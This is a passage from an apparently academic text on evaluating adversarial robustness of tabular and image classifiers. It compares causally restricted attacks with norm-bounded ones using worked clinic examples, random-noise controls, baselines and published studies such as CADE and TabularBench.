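An attack can have a high success rate without finding a particular weakness, because the model might fail under any change of that size. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares its attack with random noise of the same budget. It tests XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on detecting network attacks in two traffic datasets. The foundation models predict the labels of new rows from labelled examples supplied with those rows.

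For each model, they trained a small neural network to imitate its output, ran 50 steps of PGD on the imitation and gave the altered rows to the original model. As a control, they added random noise between −ε and ε to each column. They counted only rows that the model had classified correctly before the change. The table shows the attack's success rate minus the noise's, in percentage points, with ε in standard deviations of each column.

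| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at ε = 0.20 | 54.3 at ε = 0.30 |
| TabICL | 35.1 at ε = 0.05; 0.6 at ε = 0.50 | 0.1 at ε = 0.05; 51.4 at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 at ε = 0.30 | 52.0 at ε = 0.10; 38.6 at ε = 0.50 |

On CIC-IDS2017, noise with ε = 0.50 fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did. Nassiri and colleagues interpret the high success rate in this case as general sensitivity to changes. A small gap can also mean that neither the attack nor the noise fooled the model often, so a report needs both rates. For XGBoost on N-BaIoT at ε = 0.50, the attack succeeded 64.7% of the time and the noise 26.1%.

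They also classified every unchanged row twice and got the same answer both times, which rules out the kind of random error found in the deep Bayes classifier.

Their noise is a weak control because it changes a column by only ε/2 on average, while an optimised attack often changes most columns by the full ε. In the clinic example, uniform noise of up to 1 in the reading raises the mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.58. The earlier coin-toss tampering, which moves the reading by exactly 1, raises it to 0.75, and the gradient attack raises it to 1.31. The coin-toss tampering and the gradient attack move the reading by the same amount, so the difference between their errors comes from choosing the right direction.

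Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every column and don't enforce any rules between columns, so they describe the result as a weakness of the model that may not be exploitable with real traffic. In a causally restricted test, the noise should change only the variables in S, and the other inputs should respond to the noise as they do to the attack.

### A baseline that the attack cannot change

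Masked and propagated attacks on children and co-parents cannot change the predictions of a model that uses only the parents, so its score under attack is accurate. But the model may achieve that score by ignoring useful information.

Comparing the full model with a parents-only model shows whether the extra inputs are worth the risk. In the clinic, the exposure-only model has a mean squared error of 1 at every budget. The full model's error is e = 0.5·u_y − 0.5·u2, with a mean square of 0.5. If someone adds η to every reading, each prediction rises by 0.5η, and the mean squared error becomes

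0.5 + 0.25η².

This exceeds 1 when η is above √2, or about 1.41.

An attacker who knows the sign of each error does more damage, because every error grows by 0.5η in size. The mean squared error is then the average of (|e| + 0.5η)². For Gaussian noise, the average of |e| is √(1/π), or about 0.564, so the result is

0.5 + 0.564η + 0.25η².

This exceeds 1 when η is above about 0.68.

| Change in reading, η | Exposure only | Full model, constant shift | Full model, attacker knows the sign |
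|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.91 |

Every evaluation of a restricted attack should include a baseline model that ignores the instrument. A complicated defence with an error of 1.1 under attack improves on the full model's error of 1.31 but still does worse than this baseline.

There is also a theoretical reason to use it. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) restates the result that predicting from all the direct causes gives the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the other variables can be arbitrarily strong. When the interventions are bounded, other predictors can do better.

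Both cases occur in the clinic example when a model gives weight w to the instrument's estimate of severity and 1 − w to exposure. Against a constant shift of up to η, the best w is 1/(2 + η²), which approaches zero as η grows but never reaches it. Against an attacker who knows the sign of each error, a small weight w lowers the clean error by about 2w but lets the attacker add about 1.6wη. Once η exceeds about 1.25, any weight on the instrument raises the error under attack.

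The target's parents are not always the best baseline, because the attacker may be unable to affect some of the target's children. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) study a "stable blanket", which consists of the target's parents, the children that the attacker cannot affect directly or indirectly, and the other parents of those children. They prove that predicting from the stable blanket is at least as good as predicting from the parents when the attacker wants to maximise the error. If the clinic had a second, tamper-proof instrument with no offset and noise of variance 1, combining its reading with exposure would halve the baseline's error to 0.5.

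A masked attack could still change a co-parent in the stable blanket without updating the child to match. For masked attacks, the evaluator can instead train the baseline on every input outside S. For propagated attacks, the baseline should also leave out everything that variables in S cause.

Even the stable blanket is not always the best choice against strong attacks. In a counterexample by Kühne and colleagues, the target is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the attacker controls one of its children. A second child always equals the target when the first child is 0, and differs from the target with probability p when the first child is 1. The stable blanket is empty, so a model limited to it always predicts ½ and has a mean squared error of 0.25. A model that uses both children can keep its error at or below p(1 − p), or 0.09 for p = 0.1, whatever the attacker does, because the second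 child remains informative even though it depends on the first.

### What a wrong graph does to the score

Suppose the attacker can change exposure and the reading by up to 1 each, but cannot change the offset. The correct S contains only the reading. An evaluator who mistakes exposure for an effect of severity will add it to S, and one who mistakes the reading for a cause will leave S empty. The table gives the mean squared errors these evaluators would report, using the original severity as the correct answer.

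| Graph used | S | Full model | Exposure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | reading | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Parent treated as child | exposure, reading | 2.63 | 3.60 |
| Child treated as parent | empty | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Either mistake reverses the ranking of the two models. Treating exposure as a child makes both models look worse, especially the exposure-only model, which relies entirely on exposure. But if exposure really changes by 1, severity changes by 1 too. Measured against the new severities, the errors on the attacked rows are still 0.50 and 1.00, so the attack has found no new errors. Treating the reading as a parent makes the full model look better than it is, because the evaluator never tests its real weakness.

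Data can reveal some of these mistakes. In the clinic's graph, offset and severity are independent. If the reading caused severity, the offset would affect severity through the reading, and the two would be correlated. An evaluator with labelled data can therefore rule out an arrow from reading to severity, assuming no other path cancels the effect. But reversing the arrow between exposure and severity leaves every independence in the graph unchanged. As in the hiring example, the evaluator then needs outside knowledge, such as the order of events or an experiment that changes exposure.

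Kühne and colleagues used a causal graph that turned out to be wrong in a physical experiment. Their device shines coloured light down a tunnel past sensors at three positions, and they predicted a label computed from one of the sensors. The attacker could interfere with the two sensors at the third position. In the graph, which they inferred from published information, the sensors were related only through the light source, so the light settings were the only safe inputs. But in most of the training conditions, tests rejected the independences that this graph implies.

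They suspect a hidden cause, such as background light. Adding it to the graph brings the two sensors at the second position into the stable blanket, and using them lowered the error. The first graph would have given an evaluator too weak a baseline, making a model that used every sensor look better by comparison. A method that used data from three training conditions and no graph selected the same inputs as the corrected graph.

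### Attacked rows that break the rules

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 records correctly, and an attack changes 60 of those predictions to wrong ones. In 45 of the 60 cases, the altered record breaks a domain rule. The evaluator could report three different figures:

- 30%, if every wrong prediction counts as an error.
- 75%, if invalid records count as correct predictions.
- 55%, if the evaluator drops the 45 invalid cases and divides 30 by 55.

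The 30% figure includes errors on impossible records, so it may be below the ideal accuracy. The 75% figure is an upper bound because it counts only the 15 confirmed errors, but it treats the model as correct wherever the attack fails. An attack that always breaks the rules would leave the score at the clean accuracy of 90%. Dropping records gives neither an upper nor a lower bound in general, because it changes the test set.

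When Zhou and colleagues tested LCSA, they scored implausible records as correct, which made PGD look weaker. The 75% figure is acceptable if the evaluator also reports the 45 invalid records and then tests those cases with an attack that follows the rules. That attack might find a valid error in many of them.

AURORA, a tool from Silva and colleagues, instead gives unrealistic attacks less weight. If the distance between the altered and original records is 1.5 times a plausibility threshold, it multiplies the attack's success rate by 0.55, so 60% becomes 33%. The adjusted figure is useful for comparing attacks, but it is no longer the share of cases in which a valid attack succeeded.

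### What to report

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD evaluation, notes that robust accuracy is particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration and implementation. A causal restriction adds more choices that affect the score. For the clinic's full model, a complete report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Graph | exposure → severity → reading ← offset |
| Meaning of the columns | exposure is the patient's real exposure, and the reading is a record that someone can falsify |
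| S | reading; the attacker cannot reach the offset |
| Other inputs | held fixed (masked attack); the reading causes none of them |
| Budget | up to 1 in the reading, ℓ∞ |
| Attack | try +1 and −1 for each patient and keep the larger error |
| Steps and restarts | none, because this search is exact for a linear model |
| Mean squared error | 0.50 clean, 1.31 attacked |
| Random control | 0.75, with +1 or −1 chosen by chance |
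| Baseline | 1.00, using exposure only |
| Invalid attacked rows | none |

For a neural network, the report should also give the loss, the number and size of the PGD steps, the starting points and the number of restarts. If the model is random, the report should state how many samples the evaluator used to compute each gradient and how many times it classified each final row. For a propagated attack, the report should include the causal equations and say whether the budget limits only the direct changes or the whole row.

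*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provides a longer checklist for attacks in general and warns that completing every item is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. The same caution applies to a causal graph, so where experts disagree about an arrow that affects S, the evaluator should run the attack under each plausible graph and report all the scores.

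## How restricted attacks compare with norm-bounded ones

Suppose two evaluators test the clinic's model with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. One attacks all three inputs, and the other runs a masked attack on the reading alone. The first evaluator can produce every row that the second can by leaving exposure and offset unchanged. The masked attack's permitted set is therefore a subset of the norm ball, so its worst row can't be worse than the ball's. For any one model, true worst-case accuracy is at least as high under the masked attack as under the norm-bounded attack.

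The table gives mean squared errors for three models the clinic could use, when the attacker knows the sign of each error. The errors are relative to the original severity, so the last column assumes that someone misrecorded the exposure rather than actually changing it.

| Model | No attack | Reading may change by 0.5 | All inputs may change by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, reading and offset | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.91 |
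| Exposure and reading | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Exposure only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 |

Within each row, the error never falls when the attacker can perturb more inputs. But the subset argument applies to one model at a time, so the ranking of models can depend on which inputs the attacker can perturb. The full model has a lower error than the model without the offset when only the reading can change, but a higher error when every input can. Its absolute weights add up to 1.5, compared with 1 for the other model, so perturbing every input can change its output more.

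If every column is a record that an attacker can falsify, S contains every input and the two attacks are the same.

### Why measured scores can break this order

The subset argument is about worst cases, which real attacks often miss. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) evaluated more than 200 models in *TabularBench* and concluded that ignoring domain rules overstates robustness, even though the rules only shrink the permitted set. This is probably because attacks that ignore the rules often produce invalid records, which count as failed attacks. With ordinary training, the study found no relation between a model's robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and its robustness to attacks that follow them.

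*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared unrestricted and restricted searches using the same model, budget and basic attack, CAPGD. On Lending Club data, when the attack ignored the rules and invalid records were discarded afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. Enforcing the instalment formula at every step and masking the fields an attacker could not change raised the average to 2,832.3. An unrestricted search moves toward the most damaging point in the whole norm ball, and that point rarely satisfies the formula.

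Enforcing the rules and restricting access can also have opposite effects on the number of valid successes. On a dataset of online card payments, enforcing the rules during the search increased it, but masking the fields the attacker couldn't change reduced it.

### When neither set contains the other

Propagated attacks can fall outside the norm ball. In the SynMeasurement equations, raising the first child by 1 raises the second child by 1 and their common descendant x_D by 2. The attacker directly changed only one variable, by 1, but the new row lies outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the original row. The ball also contains rows with altered parents, which no causally valid attack on the children can produce.

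Robustness to one kind of attack therefore does not imply robustness to the other. A model that predicts y by adding the two parents is immune to every valid attack, but a norm-bounded attacker with a budget of 1 can shift its prediction by 2. Conversely, if a classifier outputs "high" when x_D exceeds 10, the same norm-bounded attacker cannot change its output for a row with x_D = 8.5, because it can raise x_D only to 9.5. A valid attack that raises the first child by 1 takes x_D to 10.5 and changes the output without changing y.

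In practice, training against unrealistic attacks sometimes protects against realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained models on attacks that ignore domain rules, then tested them with realistic attacks. For detecting botnets (networks of hijacked computers), PGD training worked perfectly, raising accuracy under the realistic attack from 0% to 100% on one dataset. For classifying film reviews, training on misspelt words raised accuracy under a synonym-swapping attack from 12% to 20%, while training on realistic synonym swaps raised it to 28%. For malware, PGD training gave little or no protection.

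Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the botnet result partly to the PGD and realistic perturbations pointing in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97. But similar directions cannot be enough for protection to carry over, because the similarity was about as high for the film reviews, where the misspelt examples covered a smaller part of the space than the realistic ones. Evaluators can't know in advance whether protection will carry over, so they still have to run the realistic attack.

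### The pendulum and face experiments

Cai and colleagues made the most direct comparison on images by running CADE alongside norm-bounded attacks. Their Pendulum dataset contains synthetic images of a pendulum, a light and a shadow, and the network classifies the pendulum's angle into one of 50 intervals. The pendulum's angle and the light's angle together determine the shadow's length and position, so the two shadow variables are children of the target and the light's angle is a co-parent. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the network predicts whether the person is young.

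To attack an image, CADE uses a generative model to estimate the causal variables behind it. It then changes some of them, works out the effects of those changes and generates a new image. Cai and colleagues tested two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and a version of each that they had adversarially trained with PGD. The table gives success rates on the two versions of ResNet-50. The gradient-based attacks used gradients from the ordinary version.

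| Data | Attack | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PGD, ℓ∞ | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| Pendulum | APGD, ℓ1 | 100.0% | 57.2% |
| Pendulum | CADE, light and shadow | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Pendulum | CADE, light only | 75.3% | 72.8% |
| Pendulum | Random, light and shadow | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| Pendulum | Random, light only | 57.7% | 59.0% |
| CelebA | PGD, ℓ∞ | 100.0% | 0.5% |
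| CelebA | CADE | 75.8% | 47.0% |
| CelebA | Random | 25.9% | 25.8% |

On Pendulum, PGD training stopped nearly all the PGD examples but almost none of the CADE examples. The two attacks' perturbation budgets are not comparable. PGD could change each pixel by at most 8/255, while CADE could change each causal variable by 30% of its range on Pendulum and 70% on CelebA. Moving a shadow turns light pixels dark, so the new image lies far outside the norm ball that the network trained on. The result confirms that robustness inside a norm ball need not extend beyond it, but it doesn't show that causal structure makes CADE strong. APGD, a version of PGD with adaptive step sizes, uses no causal information, and under a different norm it fooled the PGD-trained network 57.2% of the time.

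The 0.3% also flatters the defence, because PGD computed these examples on the ordinary network.

Random changes to the light, chosen without any gradient, succeeded between 57.7% and 59.0% of the time on the four networks. This raises a more serious doubt because, according to the theory, changing a co-parent such as the light leaves the relations between the variables intact and so should do little damage.

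Cai and colleagues offer two explanations for CADE's success with the light. The attack may use gradients to exploit weaknesses in the classifier, or the classifier may make mistakes on the generative model's imperfect images because it was trained on perfect ones. Random attacks don't use gradients, so only the second explanation can account for their success. A further test, in which Cai and colleagues drew the altered scenes with the simulator that produces clean Pendulum images, supports this explanation. Random changes to the light almost never succeeded, while changes to the shadow still did.

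Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers. The pendulum's angle ranges over 45 degrees, so if the 50 intervals are equal, each covers only 0.9 degrees. In that case, redrawing the pendulum one degree off changes the correct class. One could control for this by running each image through the generative model without changing any variable and counting how often the prediction flips, but Cai and colleagues do not report doing so.

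The simulator test suggests that the shadow is a weakness, as the theory predicts for causal children. Random changes to the shadow's length alone also fooled the PGD-trained ResNet-50 83.2% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the light. But badly drawn images account for an unknown part of the 98.6% figure, so it doesn't reliably measure how vulnerable the network is to changes in the shadow.

For CelebA, no simulator can provide the same check. Cai and colleagues suggest that CADE did less well on this dataset because the causal graph is incomplete. They describe one successful example as looking more feminine while keeping a receding hairline, a combination the network may not have learned to handle. Whether the redrawn person still looks equally young is subjective, and they report no human ratings.

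### Has the right answer survived?

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contrasts ordinary adversarial examples with the opposite failure, invariance-based examples, in which the true class changes but the model's prediction does not. A norm-bounded test counts that prediction as correct.

Tramèr and colleagues show that if the norm does not match the true classes, every budget fails in at least one of two ways. Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class. If the budget is below ε*, the test misses larger changes that don't alter the class, such as a small shift of the whole digit. If the budget is above ε*, the ball contains an image of another class, which a model that is robust over the whole ball must misclassify.

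To find such images automatically, they moved MNIST digits towards similar digits of other classes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, people relabelled 37 of 100 images. The model certified at that budget kept the original label on 96 of the 100 images but agreed with people on only 63. Robust training made this disagreement with people worse. An undefended network agreed with the new label on 33% of the images that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, while a network trained with PGD at that budget agreed on none of them.

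The effect is smaller at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, but it still lowers measured robust accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examined the 2,629 attacked images that its best network got wrong. Three people and GPT-4 classified them, and 727 no longer seemed to fit their original label. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer. Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. All three people belonged to the research team, so this is a rough estimate.

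A causally valid attack leaves the true answer unchanged if the graph is right. If the evaluator mistakes a cause of the target for an effect, the attack changes the true answer, and a larger intervention changes it more. In an example in *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026), X causes Y, each variable has variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Setting X to a moves the average of Y from 0 to ρa. With ρ = 0.8, setting X to 2 moves the average to 1.6, and setting X to 0.1 moves it to 0.08.

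A small budget therefore gives some protection against a wrong graph, and a correct graph protects against a budget that is too large. A masked attack with a small budget has both protections, but it misses large changes that a real attacker might make.

### The case for each

The main advantage of norm bounds is that they require little information. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, criticise them but call them a natural starting point, because a norm is easy to compute, doesn't depend on the task and makes projection efficient. Laboratories that disagree about a causal graph can still run the same test, which makes a leaderboard like RobustBench possible.

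Norm bounds also allow certificates that remain useful under a causal restriction. By the subset argument, a proof that a prediction is constant over the whole ball covers every masked attack with the same ε, whichever graph is correct. It also covers any propagated attack whose final row stays inside the ball. Norm-bounded attacks are usually fast as well. In the malware tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while the two attacks that respected the domain's rules took 36 and 45 seconds. But Silva and colleagues found that enforcing the constraints on tabular data added little to the total time.

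A norm ball suits tabular data poorly because it treats every column alike. Zeng and colleagues point out that a fraudster may influence transaction details or fields that applicants fill in themselves, but can't freely alter credit-bureau records, internal risk scores or account history. A model may score poorly under a norm-bounded attack only because the attack changed those columns. A causal restriction excludes changes that no attacker could make or that would alter the true answer, but it can allow large changes that a small norm ball leaves out, such as a badly falsified reading.

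Large changes can reverse which model is the better choice, as they do between the clinic's full and exposure-only models. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) reports the same pattern under random interventions of increasing strength. A test limited to small changes can therefore favour the wrong model for a setting where large changes occur.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure that needs no graph but still takes direction into account. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class, and they estimate these directions by comparing an input with training examples of other classes. The threat of a change δ to an input x is

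max over unsafe directions u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ goes in direction u, and g is the distance to the class boundary in that direction. On photographs, this separates blur and noise from changes of equal ℓ∞ size that alter the class.

The measure would not replace a causal graph for the clinic. Suppose a sicker patient has the same offset, but an exposure and a reading that are each 1 higher. Raising either exposure or the reading by 1 moves the input 0.71 in the direction of that patient. The measure therefore assigns both changes the same threat, although exposure causes severity and the reading does not.

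A norm-bounded score estimates how often a model keeps its original answer under every small change to its inputs. Muthukumar and colleagues stress that this measures stability, not correctness. It suits a clinic that expects small recording errors but doesn't know which columns they will affect. With errors of up to 0.5 in any column, the model without the offset has the lowest worst-case error, 1.57. A causally restricted score estimates how often someone who controls particular variables can make the model wrong about a fact that has not changed. If the clinic's only concern is that someone might falsify the reading by up to 0.5, it should keep the offset and use the full model, whose error is 0.84.
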